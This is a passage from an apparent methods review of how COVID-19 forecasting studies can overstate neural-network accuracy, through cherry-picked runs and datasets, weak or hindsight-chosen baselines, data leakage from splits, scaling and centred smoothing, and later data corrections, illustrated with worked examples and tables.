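Reporting only the best of several runs can make a model look better than a simple forecast that beats it on average. The transformer that Komodromos and colleagues trained on Cyprus alone did worse on average than the last-value forecast, but its error varied widely between runs. If the runs followed a normal distribution, a single run would beat the last-value forecast about 35% of the time, and the best of five would beat it about 88% of the time. *Forecasting COVID-19 Epidemic Trends by Combining a Neural Network with Rt Estimation* avoids this problem by running every model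 ten times on the Italian data and reporting the average.

Barman trained each LSTM from 100 random starts and kept the one with the lowest error on ten validation sequences that were separate from the test data. This is a legitimate way to choose a network, but a hospital that trained only one LSTM should not expect the same accuracy.

Barman also compared 20 versions of an LSTM (five designs, each with four input lengths) with ARIMA at a single setting. The main results cover ten of these versions. For next-day forecasts in the United States, the ten LSTMs had errors from 0.07% to 0.82%, and only two of them beat ARIMA's 0.15%. If Barman had reported only the best version, readers would have seen an LSTM with about half of ARIMA's error and not known that most versions did worse than ARIMA.

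### Could researchers be choosing flattering data?

A researcher who can choose among countries, dates and error measures may unintentionally pick a combination that favours one method. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of datasets could improve a method's apparent performance in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*. They tested seven classical and six deep learning methods on 13 benchmark datasets, which included retail sales, tourism and road traffic but no epidemics. For each method, they looked for the group of datasets that made it look best.

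Papers on new methods commonly use four datasets. By choosing which four to report, a researcher could make 46% of the methods look like the best and put 77% in the top three. With three datasets, the figures were more than 54% and 92%. Going from three to six datasets reduced the risk of identifying the wrong method as the best by about 40%, but 77% of the methods could still reach the top three.

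Deep networks were especially sensitive to the choice of dataset. Informer (a transformer for long series) and a convolutional network each ranked first on some datasets and last on others. Exponential smoothing and a deep network called NHITS tied for the best median rank, but exponential smoothing's rank varied less. Many COVID-19 papers use data from only one country, and a lucky choice of country exaggerates accuracy most for methods whose results vary widely.

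*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) makes the same point with a deliberately silly method for classifying time series, which throws away the first quarter of each series. The method clearly beat the standard one on 20 datasets chosen for the purpose, but not on the full archive. The paper notes that an outsider has almost no way of telling whether researchers chose a subset fairly, before computing any results.

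Roque and colleagues count random as well as deliberate selection as cherry-picking. Their figures show how selection could affect results, but not how often researchers do it. Selective publication is a related worry. If papers in which a new network loses are harder to publish, or if researchers never finish them, the published record will favour networks even when every paper is honest. For COVID-19 forecasting, this seems to be an inference, since nobody appears to have measured it. Measuring it would require a list of the comparisons that researchers started, including those they never published. The German and Polish forecasting studies, whose organisers published their plan in advance, are a rare case where such a record exists.

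Any such filter is incomplete. Helli and colleagues named the LSTM in their title but reported that an exponential smoothing method from the 1980s had less than a third of the LSTM's error.

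## How does the choice of baseline decide the winner?

Suppose a neural network forecasts weekly admissions with a mean absolute error of 80 patients. Over the same weeks, repeating the last value gives an error of 100, and exponential smoothing with a damped trend gives 75. A paper could accurately report that the network reduced error by 20% if it compared the network only with repeating the last value, but it would have to report an error about 7% higher if it used only exponential smoothing as the baseline.

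A transformer for hospital admissions came close to this in spring 2021. *County augmented transformer for COVID-19 state hospitalizations prediction* gives these mean absolute errors for the period from 15 March to 17 May:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 68.4 | 135.2 | 205.1 | 262.8 | 167.9 |
| Naive forecast | 82.1 | 145.2 | 199.0 | 246.2 | 168.1 |
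| Hub ensemble | 92.2 | 145.9 | 199.6 | 241.6 | 169.8 |
| Hub baseline | 125.7 | 181.4 | 232.0 | 277.8 | 204.2 |

In the spring, the transformer's error was on average 18% lower than the hub baseline's but only 0.2% lower than the naive forecast's. Three and four weeks ahead, it did worse than the naive forecast. In the periods just before and after, it beat the naive forecast at every horizon, by 9% to 25%.

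A naive forecast usually repeats the last value, and so does the median of the hub baseline, so the two probably started from different last values. The hub added baseline forecasts of hospital admissions only in September 2021, according to Cramer and colleagues' description of its dataset, so someone must have computed the spring forecasts afterwards.

Cramer and colleagues describe the hub's baseline as a "neutral" reference point. That is a sensible aim for a hub, which mainly needs a common yardstick for dozens of models. Recommending a deep network implies a stronger claim, that the extra complexity is worth having. To support it, the network has to beat the best simple forecast that somebody could easily have made.

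### Ten baselines for the same forecasts

*Mind the Baseline* compared forecasts from influenza and COVID-19 hubs against ten types of baseline. The share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on which baseline was used. The claim that "most models beat the baseline" could therefore be true or false of the same forecasts. None of the ten types met all of the paper's criteria for a suitable baseline. Stapper (2025) published the paper's code and data in *Baselines_Application_Data*.

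Stapper and Funk's *R Interface to ForecastBaselines.jl* describes software with ten baseline models, probably the same ten. They include the last value, the average of past values, a straight line, exponential smoothing, and a method based on similar dates in earlier seasons. For week 12 of the invented admissions series, the last value gives 300, the average of all eight weeks gives 181, and a straight line through them gives 405. If hospitals admit 380 patients that week, a network that predicted 340 beats the first two but loses to the straight line.

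The choice of baseline also changed the order of the models in *Mind the Baseline*. This may seem impossible, since dividing every model's score by the same number leaves their order intact. But it can happen if evaluators compute a ratio for each week or state and then average the ratios. Here is an invented example with the WIS for two weeks:

| | Calm week | Surge week | Average ratio to last value | Average ratio to seasonal average |
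|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 5 | 60 | 1.00 | – |
| Seasonal average | 30 | 40 | – | 1.00 |
| Model A | 5 | 45 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Model B | 9 | 36 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

Model A is clearly better when the baseline is the last value, and B looks worse than no model at all, but B is better when the baseline is the seasonal average. If the evaluators had added up the scores before dividing, B would have been ahead with either baseline, because its total is 45 and A's is 50.

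*Mind the Baseline* also found that well-calibrated baselines do not necessarily forecast well. In the German and Polish study by Bracher and colleagues, for example, the 95% intervals from exponential smoothing contained all nine outcomes for Polish cases two weeks ahead in late 2020, while those from the last-value baseline contained only six. Exponential smoothing still had the worse WIS, 37,980 against 35,107, because its intervals were so wide. An evaluator who picks a baseline for its coverage may therefore choose one that is easy to beat.

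Which baseline is hard to beat also depends on the disease. Influenza returns every winter, so an average of past seasons is informative. Infection Control Today's *Assessing the Performance of Multiple Influenza Forecasting Models* (2019) reported that most of 20 influenza models were consistently more accurate than a baseline of this kind. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics* explains that CDC's influenza and COVID-19 hubs have since used a last-value baseline. Only six of 23 influenza models beat the baseline in 2021–22, but because the baselines differed, comparing this result with the 2019 one can't show whether the models got worse.

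Keyel and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Better null models for assessing predictive accuracy of disease models*, recommend comparing West Nile virus forecasts with several simple baselines. They call the average of all past data the lowest bar. That average would have been a very low bar for COVID-19 in 2020, when each new wave could be several times larger than the last.

Even with a fixed baseline, relative scores from different seasons are hard to compare. The Center for Health Security's *June Summer Series 2026* (2026) lists a finding that models are getting better at forecasting influenza, as measured by the ensemble's improvement over the baseline. But if an ensemble's error is 80 in two successive seasons while the last-value baseline's error rises from 100 to 160, the improvement rises from 20% to 50%. The ensemble may have performed well in a harder season, or the epidemic may have followed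 steady trends, which a forecast of no change predicts poorly.

### Three reference forecasts in Germany and Poland

In the German and Polish study, Bracher and colleagues used the last value as their main reference. They called exponential smoothing and the trend rule, which continued a consistent rise or fall, additional baselines. The table shows how many entries beat each of the three, based on the published scores for two-week forecasts in late 2020. It includes entries from outside teams that gave full distributions for at least two thirds of the weeks, and counts missed weeks against them, as the organisers did.

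| Target | Entries | Beat last value | Beat trend rule | Beat exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German cases | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Polish cases | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| German deaths | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Polish deaths | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

For German deaths, which rose fairly steadily, every entry beat the last value, but only two beat the trend rule. For Polish deaths, the last value was the hardest of the three baselines to beat. Nobody could have known in advance which baseline would be hardest to beat for a given target. For Polish cases, the same number of entries beat each baseline.

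How good the ensemble looked also depended on the baseline. For German deaths one week ahead, the median ensemble had a WIS of 135. That was 49% below the last-value baseline's 263 and 29% below exponential smoothing's 190, but slightly above the 134 of the trend rule, which takes a few lines of code.

### How a baseline becomes weak

Researchers can weaken a respectable baseline by the way they run it. They can keep its settings fixed, as Barman did with ARIMA, or stop updating it with new data. A last-value forecast that receives no counts after week 8 will still predict 300 admissions in week 20, while a network that receives each new count can follow the epidemic. Something like this probably happened to ARIMA in the Kenyan comparison.

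Daily data add another problem because many authorities report fewer cases at weekends. Suppose a region reports 120 cases on each weekday and 50 on each weekend day, with no change from week to week. A baseline that repeats yesterday's count is off by 70 on Saturdays and Mondays, an average error of 20 a day. A baseline that repeats the count from the same day last week has no error. A network that had learned only part of this weekly pattern might have an average error of 10, which is half that of the first baseline but worse than the second.

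When an epidemic grows by a steady percentage, a baseline's forecast depends on whether it uses case counts or their logarithms. If weekly cases go from 100 to 200, 400 and 800, a method that repeats the latest increase predicts 1,200 next. The same method applied to logarithms predicts 1,600, which is correct if the doubling continues. If cases instead stay at 800, the logarithmic forecast is too high by 800 and the count forecast by only 400. Neither version is always the stronger baseline, so a researcher should try both on the training data.

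Unequal inputs can also decide a comparison. If a network receives case counts, mobility data and vaccination rates, while ARIMA receives only past admissions, the network may win only because of the extra data. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* suggests running the same autoregressive model with and without the additional indicator. It cites work by Reich and colleagues in which adding COVID-19 case reports did not consistently improve forecasts of hospital admissions. Extra inputs do not always help, and the only way to find out whether they do is to give them to the simple model as well.

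Default settings are harder to spot because they look neutral. In Stapper and Funk's software, an ARMA model (ARIMA without differencing) has no autoregressive or moving-average terms unless the user specifies them. Without them, the model predicts a constant, which for the invented series would be about 181 admissions when the latest count was 300. A paper could truthfully call this an "ARMA baseline". The default for exponential smoothing has no trend. These defaults are reasonable starting points, but if a researcher spends weeks tuning a network and leaves the simpler model at its defaults, the comparison partly measures the effect of the tuning.

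*EpiCastBench* (2026), a collection of epidemic datasets with reference results for several models, leaves most of the models' settings at their defaults and acknowledges that tuning could improve the results. This treats the reference models alike. But if developers tune a new model on these datasets and compare it with the published reference scores, the comparison favors the new model.

Scores copied from another study can mislead even when the original researchers tuned their models well, because the two tests may differ in their dates, targets, data or refitting schedule. The transformer paper on hospital admissions had a small version of this problem, because its comparison models from the hub fell into two groups with forecast dates a day apart.

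### "Strict baselines" for the United States and Russia

In *Strict baselines for Covid-19 forecasting and ML perspective for USA and Russia*, Sboev, Kudryshov and colleagues (2022) set out to compare neural networks with strong baselines. They used daily cases from 51 American and 86 Russian regions between March 2020 and February 2022 to predict the total number of cases per 100,000 people over the next 14, 28 or 42 days. They split the data into six equal intervals and tested on each of the last five, training on all the data before it.

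The two simplest baselines both assume that nothing will change. One multiplies today's count by the number of days in the forecast, and the other repeats the total for the preceding period of the same length. The table gives mean absolute percentage errors for most of the methods:

| Method | US, 14 days | US, 28 days | US, 42 days | Russia, 14 days | Russia, 28 days | Russia, 42 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
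| Today's count, multiplied | 60.1 | 72.1 | 86.9 | 19.8 | 33.0 | 45.9 |
| Previous period's total | 47.1 | 97.4 | 160.9 | 32.7 | 67.9 | 104.3 |
| Smoothing of daily counts | 44.9 | 53.0 | 62.1 | 18.5 | 31.9 | 47.6 |
| Smoothing of totals | 36.4 | 104.2 | 146.8 | 20.4 | 46.1 | 109.7 |
| Linear regression | 57.8 | 125.0 | 191.2 | 28.0 | 60.0 | 84.2 |
| LSTM, own country | 30.5 | 40.9 | 52.1 | 21.1 | 31.3 | 40.9 |
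| LSTM, both countries | 30.8 | 41.0 | 49.7 | 17.9 | 30.0 | 36.5 |

The LSTM trained on both countries beat every simple method in every column, but its margin depended heavily on the baseline. It reduced the error by 36% to 74% compared with linear regression. Compared with the best simple method in each column, the reduction was 15% to 23% in the United States, and 3%, 6% and 20% in Russia. If Sboev and colleagues had included only linear regression, or only the previous period's total, their network's advantage would have looked much larger.

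A "no change" forecast can repeat the previous period's total or multiply the latest daily count by the number of days being forecast. For Russia at 42 days, the network's error was 65% lower than that of the first method and 20% lower than that of the second. The previous total did worse there because a total for the last six weeks is out of date by the time a new wave is under way. For the United States at 14 days, the previous total did better than the multiplied daily count, probably because many states reported few or no cases on some days, and multiplying such a count by 14 gives a forecast that is far too low.

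The baselines were less strict in other respects. Exponential smoothing had a damped trend and a transformation similar to a logarithm, both good choices, but no term for the day of the week. Linear regression ran with nearly default settings and used 14 past totals as input, while the LSTM used 28 daily counts and was tuned on part of the training data. Most importantly, the simple methods were trained on one region at a time, while the LSTM was trained on all of them.

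The Russian results suggest that this last difference mattered. At 14 days, the LSTM trained on Russian regions alone had an error of 21.1%, worse than smoothing and worse than multiplying today's count by 14. It had the lowest error only after Sboev and colleagues added American data. They reasonably argue that a single region has too little data to train an LSTM, but linear regression can also learn from many regions, and they did not test that. The study is good evidence that a pooled LSTM beat local baselines on long horizons, but it does not show how much of the gain came from the network itself.

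### A last-value forecast with a range

Most of these comparisons score single-number forecasts. A paper that scores full distributions also needs a baseline with a sensible range, and Manokhin (2026) argues in *Report the Floor* that one particular range, built with conformal prediction, should be mandatory. Conformal prediction methods set the width of an interval from the size of past errors, without assuming that those errors follow a bell curve.

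The forecast is the last value, $y_T$, and the past errors are the $n$ absolute changes $s_t=|y_t-y_{t-1}|$. After sorting these from smallest to largest, the forecaster takes the one in position $k$:

$$y_T\pm s_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up, and $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The invented admissions series has seven changes, with sizes 10, 20, 30, 30, 40, 40 and 50. For an 80% interval, $k$ is 7, so the interval is 300 plus or minus 50, or 250 to 350. For a 95% interval, $k$ is 8, but there is no eighth change, so the method returns an infinitely wide interval. It needs at least 19 changes, or 20 weeks of data, to give a finite 95% interval.

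Manokhin tested this on 2,217 series, each with at least 1,100 observations, by predicting one step ahead 300 times per series and comparing methods on the interval score, from which the WIS is built. The simple interval beat a recent seasonal method, which Manokhin had also developed, on 71% of the series. It scored about the same as two methods that learn from data, one of them quantile regression. It lost to methods that keep adjusting their intervals as conditions change, the best of which beat it on 76% of the series.

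At longer horizons the result reversed. On six datasets with forecasts of 24 hours or 30 days, the last-value interval had the worst average rank of eight methods, because its width is the same at every horizon. Its 95% intervals contained 76% of outcomes. Those of DeepNPTS, a neural network, contained only 66%, though it ranked fourth in overall accuracy. Reporting only accuracy would have hidden how overconfident the network was.

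None of the named data sources is a collection of epidemics, and weekly COVID-19 series are much shorter than the ones in Manokhin's test. The idea is also less new to epidemiologists than to machine-learning researchers. The American hub's last-value baseline already takes its range from past changes. That range widens with the horizon, so the hub's baseline suits forecasts of one to four weeks better than Manokhin's does. Manokhin's results are a reason to include such a baseline in papers that omit it, but not to replace the hubs' version.

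Manokhin ran all the rival methods at their default settings and says the results do not describe how well they would do after tuning. Using default settings could have helped the simple method, which has nothing to tune.

### Choosing a baseline in hindsight

Critics of deep learning can also choose baselines unfairly. Suppose ten simple methods each have a true average error of 100, and chance shifts their measured errors over a short test period with a standard deviation of 10. If these shifts are independent, the lowest measured error among the ten will be about 85 on average. A network with a true error of 90 is better than all ten, but it will usually lose if a critic compares it with the one that scored best. Real baselines make many of the same mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but the effect grows with the number of baselines tried and shrinks as the test gets longer.

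In the German and Polish data, 17 of the 25 combinations of entry and target in the table above beat the last value, but only 13 beat the best of the three references for that target. No forecaster could have set the second, harder test at the time, because nobody knew in October 2020 that the trend rule would work for German deaths and fail for Polish ones.

A researcher can avoid the problem by naming the baseline before the test or by using earlier data to choose it. Manokhin gives an example of the second approach, a rule that chooses between two simple forecasts at each horizon. One repeats the latest value, and the other repeats the value from one season earlier. The rule uses whichever had the smaller typical error in the training data, so the test results cannot influence the choice. In the six-dataset comparison, this rule ranked above both simple forecasts.

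Some results hold up even against the baseline that did best in hindsight. For two-week forecasts in late 2020, the median ensemble for Germany and Poland beat the best of three baselines on all four targets, by 2% to 45%.

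## How does information from the test period reach the model?

Even against a strong baseline, a comparison is unfair if one model has used information from the weeks it is supposed to predict. This is a form of leakage, and researchers rarely intend it. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers from 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers from 30 fields. The entry closest to epidemic forecasting is a review of COVID-19 diagnosis from chest scans, which found leakage in 16 of 62 papers. The list covers only fields that somebody has checked, so it can't show how common leakage is in COVID-19 forecasting.

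### Random splits of overlapping windows

A network usually learns from windows, each pairing, say, 14 days of counts with the next day's count. Successive windows share 13 of their 14 inputs. If a researcher shuffles the windows and sets aside a fifth for testing, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the windows a day before or after a given test window is in the training set.

After a random split, the model only has to fill a gap between training rows. In the invented admissions series, suppose the row that pairs 230 with 270 is in the test set, and the later row that pairs 270 with 300 is in the training set. The two nearest training inputs are 180 and 270, and averaging their outcomes, 230 and 300, gives 265, which is off by 5. With a split by date, the last training row would pair 180 with 230, and a decision tree would predict 230, which is off by 40. A random split therefore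 hides the fact that trees can't continue a trend. It would also explain why the random forest in the Kenyan comparison did implausibly well.

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, trained an LSTM on 1,462 days of temperatures using 10-fold cross-validation, which tests the model on each tenth of the data in turn. In runs of equal length, shuffling the windows made the same network look 10% better, with an RMSE of 1.67 instead of the 1.85 it had when each tenth was a block of consecutive days.

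They also measured a subtler leak, in which the blocks stay in order but the researcher builds the windows before splitting, so that some windows contain days from both sides of a boundary. The leak lowered the RMSE by 3.7% for forecasts one day ahead and by 20.5% for three days ahead. With a single split into an earlier and a later part, the reduction was never more than 2.6%. The 20.5% is probably not all leakage, because only about a sixth of the windows in a block cross a boundary, and even perfect forecasts for all of them would lower the RMSE by about 9% if errors were spread evenly.

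Researchers can avoid both leaks by splitting the data by date before building any windows. A test window may include counts from before the split, because a forecaster would have known them, but no training window may extend past the split.

Hewamalage and colleagues cite work showing that random splits are valid for purely autoregressive models whose errors are uncorrelated over time. COVID-19 forecasts often have correlated errors, as the American hub's ensemble did when it lagged behind each rise and fall in deaths. LSTMs don't normally qualify either, because they carry a memory from one step to the next.

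### Scaling

Researchers usually rescale counts to run from 0 to 1 before giving them to a network. Suppose a state's admissions have ranged from 100 to 300 up to the forecast origin and later peak at 900. The latest count of 300 becomes 1 if the minimum and maximum come from the data up to the origin, but 0.25 if they come from the whole series.

A network trained on series from many states, scaled in the second way, can learn that every series reaches 1 at some point, so a state that has not yet exceeded 0.25 must have a much larger wave ahead. ARIMA without a constant gains nothing from this scaling, because it models changes in the counts, and rescaling the counts only rescales its forecasts.

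*REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, lists normalising training and test data together as leakage. With min-max scaling, nothing leaks if the highest and lowest counts both fall in the training period, and the leak is largest when the test period contains a record wave. Computing the minimum and maximum from only the data available at each forecast origin removes the leak. Some test values will then exceed 1, as they would have in live use.

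### Smoothing

Daily counts are noisy, so many researchers replace each one with a seven-day average. A centred average uses three days on either side:

$$\tilde y_t=\frac17\sum_{i=-3}^{3}y_{t+i}$$

Suppose a region has reported 100 cases every day up to today and will report 200 on each of the next three days. The centred seven-day average for today is $(4\times100+3\times200)/7=142.9$.

| | 3 days ago | 2 days ago | Yesterday | Today |
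|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Centred average | 100 | 114.3 | 128.6 | 142.9 |
| Average of the last seven days | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The reported cases do not yet show a rise, but the centred averages are already climbing by 14.3 a day. Extending that line gives 157.1, 171.4, 185.7 and 200 for the next four days. If cases stay at 200, the centred averages will match these values exactly, so this straight-line forecast will have an error of zero.

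Information from the test period helped the simplest method in *An empirical evaluation of mathematical, machine learning, and hybrid modeling approaches* (Satwani and Mishra, 2026), which compared five COVID-19 forecasting methods in India, the United States, Italy and Japan over 223 days. The last-value forecast had a mean percentage error of 4% to 7%, while no other method got below 55% in any country. Because both the input and the target were centred seven-day averages, "yesterday's value" included cases from the day being forecast and the two days after it, so nobody could have made that forecast at the time.

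They had already removed a different leak from an earlier version of the analysis, in which they fitted a compartmental model's transmission rate to the whole period, including the test days. They describe the final test as free of leakage.

Smoothing may have helped neural networks in Zbezhkhovska and Chumachenko (2025), *Smoothing Techniques for Improving COVID-19 Time Series Forecasting Across Countries*. They applied four smoothing methods to weekly cases in Ukraine, Bulgaria, Slovenia and Greece. One was a centred seven-week average, which includes data from the following three weeks, and they do not state that they stopped it at the forecast origin. For 12-week forecasts, a neural network with this average had the lowest RMSE in every country. For 24-week forecasts, other smoothers gave the best results. A three-week leak from the test period could produce this pattern, since it would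 matter less over a longer horizon, but four countries are too few to be sure.

Zbezhkhovska and Chumachenko also report that the centred average, or a similar method, cut the networks' RMSE by more than 60% in three countries. None of their 128 configurations used unsmoothed data, so it's unclear what the reduction was measured against.

An average of the last seven days avoids the leak. It runs three days behind a steady trend, but live forecasters face the same lag. Scoring against reported counts or weekly totals also keeps future days out of the target.

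### Wavelets and other decompositions

Some papers split a series into slow and fast components, forecast each with its own network, and add the results. Splitting the whole series at once leaks later counts into earlier values, as a centred average does. If the centred average above is the slow component, today's fast component is $100-142.9=-42.9$, even though the reported counts have been flat.

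*Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves that in the empirical wavelet transform, a common decomposition method, each component's value on a given date is a weighted sum of the data before and after it, with equal weight for dates equally far away on either side. The training data are affected too. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) points out that moving the end date of the data can change every earlier value of the components.

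According to *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021), which forecasts electricity demand, most forecasting papers that decompose their data do so incorrectly. It instead uses walk-forward decomposition, which at each forecast origin decomposes only the data up to that point and takes the latest component values as inputs. These values are the least stable because there are no later data yet to balance them. If researchers don't build the training inputs in the same way, the network will learn from cleaner components than it will receive in use.

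### Choosing a model on the test set

Early stopping ends a network's training when its error on held-out data stops falling. If the held-out data are the test set, the researcher has chosen the length of training that suits the test weeks. The same applies to choosing the number of layers or the input length, and to Helli and colleagues' choice of activation function.

The more versions a researcher tries, the more the best score on the test weeks owes to chance, as with baselines chosen in hindsight.

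Choosing inputs using data from the test period can be worse, because there are often more candidates. Among 500 series of internet searches unrelated to COVID-19, the one that best matches 20 weeks of hospital admissions will have a correlation of roughly 0.65 with them by chance alone, and more if both series change slowly. If the 20 weeks include the test weeks, the correlation will seem to hold up in the test.

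Researchers can prevent this by dividing the data into three consecutive periods, one to fit the models, one to choose among them and one to measure the chosen model's accuracy. That measurement is unbiased only if nobody changes the model after seeing it.

### One-step forecasts presented as long ones

A model tested on 100 days may have made a single 100-day forecast, or it may have made 100 one-day forecasts and received the true count after each one. The second task is much easier. If daily changes are independent, a forecast that simply repeats the last known value has a typical error 3.7 times as large 14 days ahead as one day ahead.

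Plots can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Hewamalage and colleagues show that a forecast repeating the latest observed value, updated at every step, follows the true curve with a short delay. It looks impressive because readers notice the small horizontal gap between the curves, but the error is the vertical gap.

In Satwani and Mishra's comparison, the last-value forecast received a new value every day. The compartmental model kept the transmission rate from the end of its training period for all 223 days, and the random forest's newest case count was a week old. The test therefore can't show that repeating the last value beats either model at the same horizon. *A Deep Learning Approach for COVID-19 Trend Prediction* (2020) handled this more carefully by presenting next-day and long-term predictions separately. It described the long-term ones as much harder and more valuable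 to policymakers.

A genuine 14-day forecast uses no count from after the origin. The model can feed its own predictions back in or predict all 14 days at once.

Reporting delays also shorten the true horizon. A paper may forecast "one week ahead" from the latest weekly count, but a forecaster following the CDC hub's timetable would not get that count until three days before the end of the target week.

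### Mobility, policy and other inputs

Kapoor and Narayanan describe a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. A similar problem arises when an epidemic model forecasts cases two weeks ahead using data on people's movements during those two weeks, or an index of restrictions that governments had not yet announced at the time of the forecast.

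Knowing about upcoming restrictions can be valuable, as it was for the two Polish teams that anticipated new ones in spring 2021. A retrospective model whose inputs include the dates of all restrictions has this advantage without having to predict them.

Estimates of the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, can also leak information from the test period, though less visibly. If a researcher estimates it from the whole case series, its value on a given day partly reflects later cases. Satwani and Mishra refitted their model on training data alone for this reason. Counts that authorities later corrected can leak information too. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) attributes nearly all of one AI system's reported gain in forecasting COVID-19 admissions to such corrections.

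A fair retrospective test uses only input values that were public at the forecast origin. If the model needs later values, it has to forecast them too. Taking future policy as given is legitimate, but the result is a scenario, not a forecast.

### Neighbouring regions

*A Deep Learning Approach for COVID-19 Trend Prediction* withheld several randomly chosen states, trained a network on the others, and predicted next-day values for the withheld ones. Because the network did well, the paper concluded that the network had captured a "general law" of how the epidemic evolves. But neighbouring states often have the same wave at the same time, so training data that include New Jersey's cases for all of January contain much information about New York's cases in mid-January.

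*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) calls this indirect leakage and gives the example of the pandemic, which disrupted financial series in many countries at once. It also warns of direct leakage, where a model's pretraining data include the test series itself.

Splitting the data by region is a fair test of estimating cases in a state that has stopped reporting, since the other states' current counts would be available. But to test forecasting, researchers need to end the training data on the same date in every region.

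### Do flexible models gain more from leakage?

A model with few parameters cannot memorize much leaked test data. Suppose admissions in weeks 9 to 12 of the invented series turn out to be 310, 290, 250 and 210, and a researcher accidentally includes those weeks in the training data. The single coefficient of ARIMA(1,1,0) changes from 0.92 to 0.89, and its forecast for week 12 drops from 397 to 391, still far above the true 210. In contrast, fully fitted boosted trees with one lag reproduce all four weeks exactly.

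The best measurements come from civil war prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers with shared code and data. They found leakage in four, the same four that reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a simple statistical model with one coefficient per input. The table shows results for three of these four, taken from the study's preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. The measure is AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen case of war as riskier than a randomly chosen case of peace. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

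| Paper | Model | With leakage | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | Random forest | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | Random forest | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | Boosted trees (AdaBoost) | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.81 |

With leakage, the complex models led by 0.13 or 0.14. After correction, two were slightly behind and one led by 0.01.

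In the first paper, over 95% of the values in the test set were missing. The software that filled them in used the outcomes, war or peace, that the models were supposed to predict. For example, it gave most peaceful cases agricultural export values within a narrow range. A random forest can learn that values in that range mean peace, but logistic regression can only learn that risk rises or falls as exports increase, so it could exploit less of the leak.

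This evidence concerns trees and missing data, and involves neither neural networks nor epidemics. Albelali and Ahmed tested only an LSTM, so they cannot show whether a simpler model would have gained less from leakage. It is plausible that leakage has inflated the reported accuracy of deep networks more than that of ARIMA in COVID-19 papers, but these studies don't measure this. Whether networks gain more also depends on the type of leak. A centred average leaks future values as a simple trend, which an exponential smoothing model can use as easily as a network can.

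None of the errors in the civil war papers was visible from the text alone. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about how they kept training and test data apart, but they acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

### Scores from different papers

Scores from different validation procedures may not be comparable even when nothing leaks. When Albelali and Ahmed built their windows after splitting the data, the same LSTM on the same temperature series had a three-day-ahead RMSE of 2.03 with a single split and 2.89 with 10-fold cross-validation. That 42% difference is twice as large as the biggest effect they attributed to leakage.

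The two procedures test on different days and train on different amounts of data. COVID-19 papers differ in the same ways, often without highlighting it. Two researchers may both train on the first 80% of a series and test on the rest. If one downloaded the data in August 2021 and the other in February 2022, only the second has tested a model on the Omicron wave.

Rescaling also makes errors from different papers hard to compare. Moretti and colleagues report errors on scaled data to match published benchmarks, as is common for deep networks. Suppose the models in two papers both have an error of 80 patients, and each paper divides that error by the standard deviation of its training data. If one training set ends before a big wave and has a standard deviation of 40, the scaled error is 2. If the other includes the wave and has a standard deviation of 100, the scaled error is 0.8. In a table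 of scaled errors, the second model would appear 60% better even though both are off by the same number of patients. To compare a new model with an old one, a researcher has to run both on the same forecast origins and score them in the same units.

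## How much do later data corrections improve a retrospective forecast?

Health authorities keep correcting counts after they first publish them, so a model fitted only to earlier weeks can still use information that was not available on the forecast date. In the best-documented case, an AI system from Google made retrospective forecasts of COVID-19 admissions with 11% less error than the CDC hub's ensemble, but a re-analysis traced nearly all of that advantage to corrected data.

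### The same model with two versions of last week

Admissions counts can change after they are first published because some hospitals report late, some miss a week, and authorities reclassify patients. Suppose that in the invented admissions series, hospitals had reported only 240 of the 300 admissions for week 8 by the forecast deadline. A forecaster working that week would see admissions fall from 270 to 240, while a researcher who downloaded the series a few months later would see them rise from 270 to 300.

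The table shows what each of them would predict for week 9, if hospitals eventually report 330 admissions and the ARIMA coefficient stays at 0.9155 (0.92 when rounded):

| | Forecast from 240 | Error | Forecast from 300 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 240 | 90 | 300 | 30 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0) | 212.5 | 117.5 | 327.5 | 2.5 |

The researcher's ARIMA forecast is closer by 115 admissions, although both forecasts come from the same model. A new method gets a similar advantage when a paper runs it on final data and compares the results with forecasts from a hub's archive.

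Running every method on the final data stops any one method from gaining an advantage through later corrections, but it can still produce the wrong ranking. In the example, ARIMA easily beats a forecast that repeats the last value when both use final data, but loses to it when both use provisional data. This is because ARIMA uses the latest change as well as the latest count, and the change has the wrong sign in the provisional data. A neural network that has learned to follow trends could do worse on provisional data for the same reason.

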